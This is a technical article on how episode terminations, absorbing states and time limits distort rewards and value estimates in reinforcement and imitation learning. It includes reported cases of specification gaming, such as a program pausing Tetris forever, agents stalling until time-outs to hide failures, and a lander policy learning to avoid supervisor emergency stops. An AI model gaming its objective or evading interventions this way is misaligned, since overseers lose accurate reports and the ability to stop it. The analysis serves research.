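In the three-state example, suppose $D$ is also 0.5 in the absorbing state, so the agent keeps earning 0.693 per step after reaching the goal. If the other rewards stay the same, the expert's path now has a return of about 69.7 and the detour 69.0. Stepping back no longer gives the agent extra time to collect reward.

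Kostrikov and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated Kuka robot arm, which had to reach a chosen block as quickly as possible in one task and push one block next to another in a second task. People provided 600 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset. The agent completely failed to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour when its reward was $-\log(1-D)$ during the episode and zero after the ending, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which includes the repair, learned the behaviour quickly.

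Orsini and colleagues provide broader evidence from more than 500,000 trained agents. In five of their ten tasks, episodes varied in length and lasted longer when the agent behaved better. On these tasks, $-\log(1-D)$ performed much better than the other reward formulas when the ending counted as zero. This advantage disappeared once the absorbing state had a learned reward, which suggests that much of it came from the sign of the formula's reward. They call an explicit absorbing state "crucial" in such tasks.

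The documentation of `imitation`, an open-source library of these algorithms, describes a deeper problem. Designers usually end an episode at success or failure, so the rule for ending it reveals much about the goal. In some common test tasks, an agent needs to learn only whether the reward is positive or negative. The repair lets all the algorithms exploit this clue equally, but doesn't remove it. This matters to anyone comparing imitation algorithms, but less to someone who only wants a working robot.

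### EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the three-state example into a pair of diagnostic tasks. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until step 10 or move from the second state to a terminal one. Every state gives +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the best policy is to keep alternating. Every state gives −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to leave at the first opportunity. An algorithm with a fixed bias towards staying or leaving does well on one task and badly on the other.

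Freire and colleagues gave the imitation algorithms demonstrations from an optimal expert and ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds. Three programs that all implement GAIL produced opposite results:

| Program | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL in the imitation library | Expert level | Worse than random |
| GAIL in Stable Baselines | Expert level | Worse than random |
| GAIL in Justin Fu's inverse_rl code | Worse than random | Expert level |
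| Learning from preferences | Varies from random to expert | Varies from random to expert |

The first two programs favoured long episodes and the third favoured short ones. A researcher who tried only one program on one task could conclude that GAIL works perfectly or that it doesn't work at all.

The preference learner failed because its data did not determine the constant in the reward. It ignored early endings and compared clips of equal length, which all had the same total reward. The learned reward therefore stayed at its random starting values, and its sign was correct in some runs by chance.

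The imitation library now refuses by default to train GAIL, AIRL or its preference learner on tasks whose episodes vary in length. Users can override the check, and the documentation accepts some reasons for doing so. For example, if a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if it falls over, knowing that falling is bad helps very little with the cube. The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning, which learns from single transitions and can't exploit episode length.

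### When some endings are failures

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) examines another weakness of a learned absorbing reward. Discriminator-Actor-Critic uses the same absorbing state for every termination. Reaching a goal and falling into lava both lead to a state whose only nonzero entry is the marker, so both earn the same $r_a$ forever. The classifier can still give a low reward to the final step into the lava, but this changes the reward for only one step, while the absorbing rewards that follow are together worth 99 times $r_a$.

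Jena and colleagues compared the reward formulas in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode, and the agent succeeds only if it has already opened the red door. In DistShift, both the goal and the lava end the episode. The success rates below come from three random seeds with 20 test runs each.

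| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\log D$ | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| $\log D$ with $D$ fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The 26% in GoToDoor is close to the 25% an agent would get by opening a door at random, which fits the objection well. But Discriminator-Actor-Critic also trailed in DoorKey, where there is only one kind of ending to learn. Jena and colleagues had rebuilt the method around a different learning algorithm, and they suspect that learning the extra reward slowed it down. So some of the gap may not come from confusing good and bad endings.

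The last row is their proposal, which they call a neutral reward function because it can be positive or negative. It is the AIRL formula. They justify it with an idealised classifier that gives $+R$ for every expert action and $-R$ for every other action. An agent that stops just short of the goal and alternates between the two collects

$$-R + \gamma R - \gamma^2 R + \dots = -\frac{R}{1+\gamma}$$

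from that point on, whereas finishing earns $+R$. Looping therefore never pays. Ending early by a wrong action doesn't pay either, because the agent receives $-R$ where the expert receives $+R$. With a reward that is never negative, by contrast, the agent would earn 0 for a wrong action instead of $-R$, and looping would beat finishing at any $\gamma$ above about 0.618.

The argument applies to agents that can already follow most of the expert's path. An agent that picks the expert's action with probability $q$ earns an average of $(2q-1)R$ per step, which is negative when $q$ is below one half. The agent then does better to end the episode, which is the early-training problem Kostrikov and colleagues described. The demonstrations in the grid worlds were only about ten steps long, so agents may have got past this stage quickly. Jena and colleagues also didn't test tasks such as Hopper, where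 the agent has to keep the episode going.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Later results suggest that the AIRL formula isn't neutral in general. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) found that both it and $\log D$ did poorly on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. They think this was probably because both gave mostly negative rewards, so agents learned to end their games early. They avoided the problem in simulated robot tasks by making every episode last exactly 1,000 steps, but they let the games end naturally because a fixed length made performance in them significantly worse.

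Their own approach was to have a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, propose and combine reward formulas. The best of about 200 candidates was

$$r(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sigmoid}(x)\,(\tanh(x) + 1), \qquad x = \log D - \log(1-D)$$

This reward always lies between 0 and 1, so the agent still gains by surviving, but it gains very little when it imitates poorly. At $x = -2$, which Chirra and colleagues associate with random behaviour, GAIL's original formula gives about 0.127 per step and the new one about 0.002. If the agent survives forever at that level with $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted total is 12.7 under the original formula and 0.2 under the new one. The new formula beat GAIL's on the MinAtar games, and the sign of the reward can't explain the gain because neither formula is ever negative. Chirra and colleagues did not include a task like the Kuka arm's, where the main risk is that the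 agent lingers near the goal.

Robotics researchers also choose the sign to suit the task. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) rewards natural-looking movement with

$$r = \alpha \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(d-1)^2\right)$$

where $d$ is the classifier's score and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The reward is never negative, so if a fall ends the episode, it also gives the robot a reason to stay upright.

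Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, made the opposite choice for tasks that end at success. They improved pi-0.5, a large pretrained model for controlling robots, using a reward learned from demonstrations. The unmodified reward is positive for expert-like actions, and they warn that an agent could "stay alive" to collect it and never finish the task. They therefore subtracted the largest reward found in the demonstrations and set any remaining positive values to zero, so that every step was penalized.

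The success rate rose from 14% to 92% on a threading task, but only from 22% to 27% on nut assembly, the hardest task. Scherer and colleagues didn't compare versions with and without the shift, so these results don't show how much it contributed. The shift also suits only tasks where the robot can end the episode only by succeeding. If dropping the object also ended the episode, the robot could learn to drop it to avoid further negative reward.

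Other recent systems learn to estimate progress, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. Rewarding the agent with its current progress at every step brings back the survival bias. An agent that advances steadily to completion over 100 steps collects 50.5, while one that jumps to 0.9 and stays there collects 90 in the same time. *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves that, without discounting, any progress reward that lacks the form $h(\text{new}) - h(\text{old})$ for some function $h$ gives a net reward or penalty for some closed loop.

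Discounting complicates this, because a gain now outweighs an equal loss one step later. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) warns that plain progress differences then reward stagnation in a safe but unfinished state. Its remedy is potential-based shaping, a 1999 technique that multiplies the new progress value by $\gamma$ before subtracting the old one. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds the same kind of term to the environment's own reward. If $p_t$ is the estimated progress at step $t$, the additions over an episode of $n$ steps sum to

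$$\beta\left(\gamma^n p_n - p_0\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets their size. Everything in between cancels, but the final progress remains. An agent that quits at $p_n = 0.9$ would keep a bonus for having nearly finished, unless the training code sets the progress value to zero at termination. Here, then, a zero at the ending is what keeps the shaping term from changing the best policy.

Language models that write reward code can reintroduce the older problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the rewards these models write often don't follow the shaping formula, and that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes. A milestone bonus given only once doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which behaviour scores best.

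An agent can also misjudge endings without any explicit reward. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies contrastive reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions tend to lead to a given goal by comparing states that followed them with states that didn't. If half the attempts on a risky route end in failure, the comparison leaves out the futures those failures cut off, so the route looks better than it is. The paper's method, Safe-CRL, estimates how much of the future survives and uses that estimate both to judge actions and to choose them. This resembles Martin and colleagues' treatment of death as missing probability. Safe-CRL needs only one bit, whether the episode ended in failure, and it counts reaching the time limit without failing as survival.

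## What does a time limit do to the return?

Much training code assigns a future value of zero whenever an episode ends, even if the episode was cut off only to keep training episodes short. Whether zero is correct depends on the purpose of the time limit.

Pardo and colleagues distinguish tasks with a natural time limit from tasks without one. When the task is to score as many points as possible in a five-minute game, nothing that happens afterwards counts, and the agent needs to observe how much time remains. Walking has no natural limit, but designers interrupt training anyway so that the robot practises from many starting positions. The learning algorithm then needs an estimate of the rewards the robot would have earned after the interruption.

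### When the limit belongs to the task

If the episode ends at step $T$, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

The return from step $t$ sums $T-t$ rewards, so the same position can be worth a lot early in the episode and very little near the end. The remaining time is therefore part of the state. An agent without a clock cannot tell apart two situations that differ only in the time left, so the ending seems random to it. The apparent probability of ending in a given state also depends on the agent's behaviour. For the starting state, it is $1/T$ per step if the agent stays there for a whole episode of $T$ steps, and zero if the agent always leaves at once.

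Pardo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task called Last Moment. The agent starts in state A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. In a 10-step episode, jumping on the first step gives a return of −8, and jumping on the last gives +1. An agent that observes the time remaining can learn to wait nine steps and then jump, but an agent that doesn't can do no better than never jumping.

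In another of their tasks, Queue of Cars, a driver stuck in slow traffic has to reach an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 probability of causing a crash, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. With one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and staying with probability 0.5, so the driver should overtake. With two steps left, staying first and overtaking only if that fails succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, because a crash would remove the second chance. The driver should therefore stay until the final step and then overtake. Pardo and colleagues found that agents that could see how much time remained learned to adjust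 their risk-taking this way, while agents that couldn't learned worse behaviors that varied with the random seed.

The gamble is correct under the stated reward, because a crash on the last step lowers the return no more than any other way of missing the exit. If the designer cares about crashes, the reward has to penalize them. In this example, a crash penalty above 3 would make staying in the queue better even on the last step.

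Pardo and colleagues also added the remaining time to the observations in 19 simulated control tasks, most of which had a limit of 1,000 steps. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between collecting experience and making small changes to the policy. This clock improved performance and stability on many of the tasks. At $\gamma = 0.99$, agents without a clock often kept pace at first and then levelled off, because better agents survive to the limit more often and so reach more endings they can't predict. At $\gamma = 1$, training without a clock often diverged. On an inverted pendulum, the agent with a clock learned that the expected return shrinks as time runs out, while the agent without one learned a roughly constant value for the whole episode.

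On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents that could see the time remaining in a 300-step limit learned to throw themselves forward just before the end to gain a little extra distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. The policy suits a 300-step race but is poor for a robot that has to keep moving, so showing the agent the time remaining is the wrong fix when the limit is only a training convenience.

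Planning problems outside robotics have the same difficulty. In *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014), a policy that plans one day at a time has an incentive to empty the battery before the day ends, because leftover energy counts for nothing. In practice, the operator would run the policy again the next day and could still sell that energy. The paper's remedy is to solve the problem once with a final value of zero, then again, using the first answer as the value of any remaining energy. In an informal test, this stopped the policy from draining the battery. Another remedy is to end the planning period when the battery would be nearly empty anyway.

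### When the limit only helps training

The usual method of estimating values moves the estimate for each state towards a target. Let $r$ be the reward just received, $s'$ the next state and $\hat v(s')$ its estimated value. Pardo and colleagues give the target as

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{after a termination} \\ r + \gamma \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a training time limit} \end{cases}$$

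When a time limit cuts off an episode, the learner can still include the rewards that would have followed in its estimate of the return. "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" calls this partial-episode bootstrapping.

Suppose a robot earns +1 per step and could walk forever. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its value is 100. If the training loop stops the robot after 200 steps and the learner treats this as a death, the target for the last step is 1, when it should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. For simplicity, suppose also that all walking states look alike to the learner, so that one step in 200 appears to be fatal. The estimate then settles where

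$$v = 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{199}{200}\, v$$

which gives $v \approx 66.9$. The bias changes with the length of the limit and the discount factor:

| Training limit | Estimate at $\gamma = 0.99$ (correct value 100) | Estimate at $\gamma = 0.999$ (correct value 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 33.6 | 47.7 |
| 200 steps | 66.9 | 166.8 |
| 1,000 steps | 91.0 | 500.3 |

False deaths at the time limit lower the estimated values of good states the most. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 200-step limit, the estimate for stable walking drops from 100 to 66.9, while the estimate for a robot that will fall in ten steps drops only from about 9.6 to about 9.4. The learner therefore underrates the advantage of stable walking. It can also learn to quit: if some action ended the episode with a reward of 80, the agent should refuse it and keep walking, but it would accept because 80 exceeds its estimate of 66.9.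 This is a learning error, since walking yields the higher return under the given reward.

### Two goals on a grid

Pardo and colleagues used one small grid to show both mistakes. Reaching the top-right corner gives a reward of 50, and reaching the bottom-left corner gives 20. Each move carries a penalty of 1, standing still carries none, and the training loop ends every episode after three steps. The agent starts in a random cell and learns by Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.99$.

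The standard learner has no clock and treats the cut-off as a termination. In the cells next to the two goals, its values settle at 49 and 19. Elsewhere, about a third of its moves happen on the last step, so its values follow

$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(-1 + \gamma \max_{s'} v(s')\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1)$$

where $s'$ ranges over the neighbouring cells. Starting from 49 and working outwards, this gives about 31.3 for a cell two moves from the richer goal, 19.7 at three moves and 12.0 at four.

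The last figure, 12, is wrong for either task the designer might have intended. If the three-step limit is part of the task, an agent four moves from the goal can't reach it, and its best option is to stand still for a return of 0, unless it can reach the other goal in time. If the limit is only for training, walking to the goal is worth about 44.6. The value of 12 comes from mixing updates that bootstrap with updates that don't.

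The three versions of the agent learned different behaviour:

| Agent | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|
| No clock, cut-off treated as termination | Heads for the nearest goal, even with too little time to reach it |
| Sees the clock | Heads for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stands still |
| Bootstraps at the cut-off | Heads for the goal worth 50 |

The second agent is right for a three-step task and the third for an unlimited one. An agent that learned from complete returns, without bootstrapping, would not spread value to cells too far from a goal to reach it in time. But it would still need to know the time in Last Moment.

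### How much the repair helps

For tasks without a natural time limit, Pardo and colleagues trained agents to control Hopper and the two-legged robot Walker2d in episodes of at most 300 steps, then tested them for up to a million. Agents that bootstrapped at the cut-off did significantly better than standard PPO. One Hopper agent trained only on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a third task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. Bootstrapping again gave a large advantage.

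Bootstrapping at the time limit also helped when the learner reused old experience. Many algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. An earlier study had found that a large buffer could badly slow down learning, and Pardo and colleagues reproduced this on a grid with a 200-step limit. Once the learner bootstrapped at the limit, the size of the buffer made almost no difference. They attribute the slowdown to the agent reaching the time limit in different places as it learns, so old timeouts recorded as true endings no longer match its current behaviour.

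In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once, with episodes limited to 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. They found that many other programs avoid the problem by assuming that time-outs never happen or come only at the end of a batch of data. Rudin and colleagues couldn't assume this, because each robot took so few steps between policy updates that a single episode spanned many updates. They therefore bootstrapped at the limit. They explain that falls don't need bootstrapping because they can be predicted from the robot's observations, whereas the end of the time limit can't.

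In *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*, a GitHub discussion, a maintainer said that, as they understood it, handling time limits correctly doesn't usually change performance much. This is compatible with the other results, since Pardo and colleagues note that agents can do well despite the error if they rarely reach the limit, if the discount factor is small, or if their observations contain clues about the time, such as the distance travelled. But the maintainer gave no measurements, and a robot that trains in short episodes with a high discount factor has none of these protections.

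Designers can also avoid bootstrapping by letting episodes run longer. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps collecting rewards past the nominal limit until the missing remainder must be small. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, $m$ extra steps leave an error of at most

$$\frac{\gamma^m r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

for every step before the nominal limit. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, getting the error below 1 takes 459 extra steps. That is cheap for a 1,000-step episode but expensive for a 50-step one.

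### Why Gym replaced "done"

A learner can apply the right target only if the environment reports why the episode ended. Before version 0.26, Gym returned a single "done" signal. It recorded time limits separately, but in a dictionary of extra information that many programs never read. Their target was in effect

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{done})\,\hat v(s')$$

so every cut-off removed the future value. Version 0.26 replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The correct target uses only the first:

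$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{terminated})\,\hat v(s')$$

The training loop still resets the environment if either signal is true.

The Farama Foundation blames missing documentation for the confusion. On 21 July 2022, its developers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial". (DQN, or deep Q-network, is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table.) Only the tutorial for TensorFlow Agents, a Google library, handled termination and truncation correctly. That library's environments return a discount factor instead of "done". The factor is zero after a termination and keeps its usual value after a truncation. White's proposal for joining episodes together uses the same technique.

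Gym's developers considered copying this but decided against it, arguing that a discount belongs to the method of solving a task, while Gym was supposed to describe only the environment. They also worried that users wouldn't be able to tell whether a tutorial had switched to the new interface. They rejected a modified "done" that carried extra information because old programs would have kept running with the same mistake. Returning one more value instead made old code fail visibly, so its owners had to look at it.

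The two signals still depend on the designer choosing the right label. According to *Terminations*, the documentation page of the robotics library mjlab, the library reports a time limit as a failure unless the designer marks it as a time-out. In the forum post *Migrating from StableBaselines3, not able to reproduce results*, a user reported accidentally treating the step limit as a termination while rewriting an environment. The value estimates collapsed as a result in two training libraries.

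### Automatic resets

Training programs often run many copies of an environment in parallel. They usually reset each copy as soon as its episode ends, because waiting for the others to finish would waste computing time. This makes it easy to lose the episode's last observation, which the learner needs to compute $\hat v(s')$.

Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes the three modes that Gymnasium has supported since version 1.1:

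| Mode | When the reset happens | Where the final observation is |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step | On the following step, which ignores the agent's action | In the usual place |
| Same-step | Within the step that ends the episode | In a separate field, because the new episode's first observation takes its place |
| Disabled | When the training code asks for it | In the usual place |

Next-step mode creates a false transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next, which the training code must leave out. Same-step mode has no false transitions, but the learner must fetch the final observation from the separate field. *The Value of Autoresetting* recommends next-step mode for environments that are slow to reset, such as Atari games, because the other copies can step while one resets.

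A learner that ignores the separate field will bootstrap from the wrong state. Suppose a robot is lying on the floor when time runs out, a state with a true value of 5, and the new episode starts with it standing, a state with a value of 90. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the future part of the target should be $0.99 \times 5 = 4.95$, but the learner uses $0.99 \times 90 = 89.1$. It thus credits the agent for the reset and learns to value lying on the floor near the time limit almost as highly as standing.

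*BraxAutoResetWrapper discards terminal observation, breaking correct value bootstrapping on truncation*, a bug report about Google DeepMind's MuJoCo Playground, describes how this collection of robot environments labelled truncations correctly but overwrote the final observation at the reset. Learning code could therefore detect when to bootstrap but had no access to the state it needed. In *Preserve terminal observation in BraxAutoResetWrapper for truncation bootstrap*, dparikh79 (2026) proposed saving the observation. A maintainer called the bug "a really good catch" but replied that saving the observation wasn't enough, since the learning code also had to use it.

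Keeping the extra observation takes memory. *Design Decisions*, from the documentation of another environment library, gxm, accepts that truncated steps will need twice the space for observations. The library lets users turn the feature off if their episodes never hit a limit. A placeholder saves the space but can cause errors. lin-erica (2026) reported that TorchRL, a library for the PyTorch framework, filled the missing observation with "not a number" values, which broke the later calculations. Filling it with zeros might have been worse, because the calculations would have run and given wrong answers.

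### Cut-offs that still count as failures

Training code can also split an episode across several rollout windows. *rl-triton* (2026) distinguishes terminations and truncations from the edge of a rollout window, where the learner pauses to update the policy while the episode continues. The learner should bootstrap at this edge too.

MatthewCWeston (2026), in *Fix two substantial edge cases in PPO's value target calculation*, found that RLlib, a popular training library, was marking the last step of every recorded piece of an episode as a termination. A reviewer tested this with an environment that counts from 0 to 10 and gives +1 per step. In one batch, state 5 had a target of 4.90 when the recording ran to the end of the episode, and 1.00 when it stopped one step after state 5. The corrected code adds the estimated value of state 6 to the second target. An untrained network's estimate is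 close to zero, so the fix changes little at first, but the target approaches 4.90 as the estimates improve.

The evidence is less clear in a dispute over ksim, K-Scale Labs' library for training robots. In July 2025, TheWill-Of-D (2025) proposed a change, *FIX*, arguing that the library penalised robots for reaching the time limit and could teach them to avoid stable gaits. The code did set the next state's value to zero at the time limit, but a maintainer replied that it also added the estimated future value to the final reward, so that "it looks as if the termination never happened".

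If so, the two steps cancel out. With a reward of 1, a future worth 100 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is already 1 + 99 = 100. Adding the next state's discounted value again would count the future twice and give 199. TheWill-Of-D reported that chaotic movements disappeared after the change, but training was still under way and there was no comparison run. The maintainer asked for one, and the penalty remains unproven without it.

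*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives a controlled example, although the cut-off came from a simulated supervisor rather than a clock. The supervisor pressed an emergency stop when a lunar lander behaved badly. The researchers started from a policy that could already do part of the task and gave no reward or penalty for interventions, so further training should have left the policy roughly as it was. When they marked each stop as a termination, the loss of all future reward acted as an implicit penalty. The policy learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed.

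Pronovost and colleagues wanted the supervisor's feedback to improve the policy without changing how the task worked, so they treated a supervisor's stop as a truncation and bootstrapped from the next state. This let them set the penalty for an intervention separately, at 1 per stop. Tennenholtz and colleagues treated a passenger's decision to stop the car as a termination, which was also reasonable because the ride in their task was over at that point.

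The same confusion can distort the evaluation of a finished policy. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) considers recorded robot attempts that ended at a time-out. Scoring them all as failures underestimates policies that are slow but competent, because the robot might have succeeded with more time. The paper uses values learned from other attempts to estimate how close each interrupted attempt was to success.

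### Incentives that bootstrapping leaves in place

Bootstrapping at a cut-off gives a better estimate of the return, but it does not change which behaviour earns the most. In the example task, an agent that pauses until step 100 receives nothing and could go on receiving nothing afterwards. If the learner treats step 100 as a truncation, it adds an estimated future return of 0 to the 0 already received, so pausing still has a higher return than an attempt, which is worth −2.

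With a step reward of +1, bootstrapping at the time limit raises the estimated value of pausing. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a pause of 100 steps up to the limit is worth about 63.4 if the learner counts nothing after the limit, and 100 if it bootstraps. The higher value is correct for an agent that could pause forever, so a designer who wants the agent to finish the task has to change the reward or the rules on pausing.

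The estimate can also be wrong if training never reaches the later part of the task. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a January 2026 paper, constructs a task in which a greedy policy receives +1 for each of $H+1$ steps and then a penalty of $M$, while a patient policy receives 0 throughout. A learner that adds up only the first $H$ rewards rates the greedy policy higher, however large $M$ is. With $H = 10$ and $M = 1{,}000$, the greedy policy's return appears to be 10 but is actually −989.

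Bootstrapping at step 10 would correct this only if the learner had a good estimate of what comes next, and it can't get one from episodes that always start at the beginning and stop before the penalty. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting training episodes from sufficiently varied states, so that some begin beyond the point where others end.

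## How can an agent gain by pausing, stalling or leaving the task unfinished?

An agent can put off a loss, sometimes forever, by keeping an episode open. The best-known case is a program that paused Tetris just before losing and never resumed. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes how the program plays Nintendo games without being given their rules.

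### How Murphy's program came to pause Tetris

The program first infers what counts as progress from a recording of a person playing. The Nintendo Entertainment System has only 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and its games usually keep the score, the level and the player's position at fixed places in it. Murphy assumed that winning means some of the values stored there go up. One value is often not enough to track progress. In Super Mario Bros., for example, going from World 1-4 to World 2-1 raises the world number but lowers the level number. The program therefore looks for ordered lists of memory locations and compares two moments in the game by the first location on a list where their values differ, as in alphabetical order.

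It extracts many such lists from the recording and gives each one a weight:

$$w = V_{\text{last}} - V_{\text{first}}$$

Here $V$ ranks the list's values at a given frame among all the values in the recording, on a scale from 0 to 1. A list that starts at its lowest value and finishes at its highest gets a weight close to 1. The game's score does this, but so does a counter that rises with every frame. In Tetris, some of the lists appeared to contain such counters.

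The program then searches for button presses that raise these numbers. It runs the game in an emulator, which can save the game's exact state and return to it. It keeps 40 candidate sequences of 50 to 800 frames, or up to about 13 seconds of play, built mostly from ten-frame snippets of the person's button presses. At each step, it tries different button presses for the next ten frames, plays the candidate sequences after each option, and commits to the option with the most promising results.

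This is a search program with no learned policy and no reward. It still maximises a number, so a flaw in that number has the same effect as a flaw in a reward. Murphy explains that waiting usually raised some of the values because of the frame counters and a memory location that tracks the position in the music. At times during development, the snippet "press no buttons" gained so much weight that every candidate consisted of waiting. Murphy limited the weights and kept some candidates completely random, which made the search more varied, but waiting still counted as progress.

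The Tetris recording included presses of the start button, which advances through the menus and also pauses the game. Placing a piece earns a few points, so the program stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. Once the screen was nearly full, the candidate sequences were long enough to reach the end of the game, and the program paused right before the piece that would have ended it.

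### What a delay is worth

Suppose an agent will incur a loss if it continues a task, but can pause first. If pausing gives zero reward and there is no discounting, a temporary pause leaves the total loss unchanged, so the agent gains only by pausing forever. Its return is then zero, which it prefers to any continuation with a negative expected return. Much of the theory of undiscounted tasks excludes this by assuming that never finishing gives a return of negative infinity.

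With discounting, even a temporary pause helps an agent that expects a loss, because a loss $L$ postponed by $k$ steps is discounted to $\gamma^k L$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 20 shrinks to about 18.1 after a delay of 10 steps, 7.3 after 100 and 0.13 after 500. Delay shrinks future gains by the same factor, so an agent that expects to do well has no reason to wait.

A step cost $c$ can make the delay too expensive. The agent then faces the same choice as one that must pay a penalty to quit: it does best either to take the loss at once or to wait forever. Waiting is better when

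$$c < (1-\gamma)L$$

For a loss of 20 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the step cost has to exceed 0.2 to prevent endless waiting.

An agent facing a loss can avoid it by stalling until the time limit if the episode then ends with a payoff of zero. With $m$ steps left and a penalty of $c$ per step, stalling lowers the undiscounted return by $cm$. If the penalty is 0.1 and the loss is 20, stalling gives a higher return than taking the loss whenever fewer than 200 steps remain. Bootstrapping at the cut-off puts the loss back into the estimated return if the loss was inevitable, but not if the agent could have kept pausing.

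Any other way of ending a task without being judged works the same way. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public copy of the master list of reported exploits, includes game-playing programs that Salge and colleagues evolved in 2008. Programs that lost a game were more likely to be removed from the population, so several of them evolved ways to crash the game.

### The example task with a step cost

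In the example task, quitting and pausing tied at 0, ahead of an attempt worth −2. Suppose the designer now charges 0.1 per step, without discounting:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the task | −2 − 10 × 0.1 | −3 |
| Quit at once | no steps | 0 |
| Pause until step 100 | −100 × 0.1 | −10 |

The step cost removes the advantage of pausing, but quitting is still the best choice. The step cost also raises the success rate the agent needs before trying beats quitting, from about 67% to 70%.

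The cost may also fail to stop a pause that begins later. Suppose the agent can pause in the middle of an attempt, though it can still quit only at the start, and that after nine steps it can see whether the attempt is about to fail. Accepting the failure gives a total return of −21. Pausing until step 100 gives −10, so the agent stalls. Its expected return from starting an attempt is then

$$0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 1.4$$

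Starting is now better than quitting. Over a thousand attempts, this agent would record about 600 successes, 400 time-outs and no failures, which looks like the record of a careful agent that sometimes runs out of time. To make accepting the failure better than stalling, the designer would have to raise the per-step penalty above about 0.22 or score a time-out as badly as a failure.

### Passing in Go

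In the board game Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone, and consecutive passes normally end the game. *Specification Gaming Examples* reports that a reimplementation of AlphaGo learned to pass forever if passing was an allowed move, and credits the example to Xuanyi Chew. *A Funny Thing Happened On The Way to Reimplementing AlphaGo in Go* (Chew, 2018) presents the project, a version of AlphaZero written in the programming language Go. AlphaZero learns without human games by repeatedly playing against itself, training on the results and testing the new network against the old one.

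The list's one-line entry omits how the program scored a game in which both players only passed, so it's unclear whether passing was an exploit or a learning error. If such a game counted as a draw, a player expecting to lose would have an incentive to pass. Under normal scoring, White wins on an empty board because it receives extra points for moving second, so Black's passes would be a learning error.

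A second case looks more clearly like a learning error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 5\*5 Multiplayer Go* (2024) trained an AlphaZero-style program to play three-player Go on a 5×5 board. The network predicted each player's final score, and the program's goal was to maximise its own score. But it began passing in positions where it could still have gained points. Self-play may reinforce this habit, because games that end early provide few examples of what further play would have earned.

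The researchers removed passing from the network's choices and allowed it only when a player had no moves left, or none except filling its own eyes (single empty spaces inside a group of stones that help keep it alive). This prevents stalling while a useful move remains, but it can also force a bad move. In some Go positions, whichever player first moves into a shared empty point loses stones. A player with only such moves left should pass, but the rule forbids it because those moves don't fill an eye.

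### Running away and handing over control

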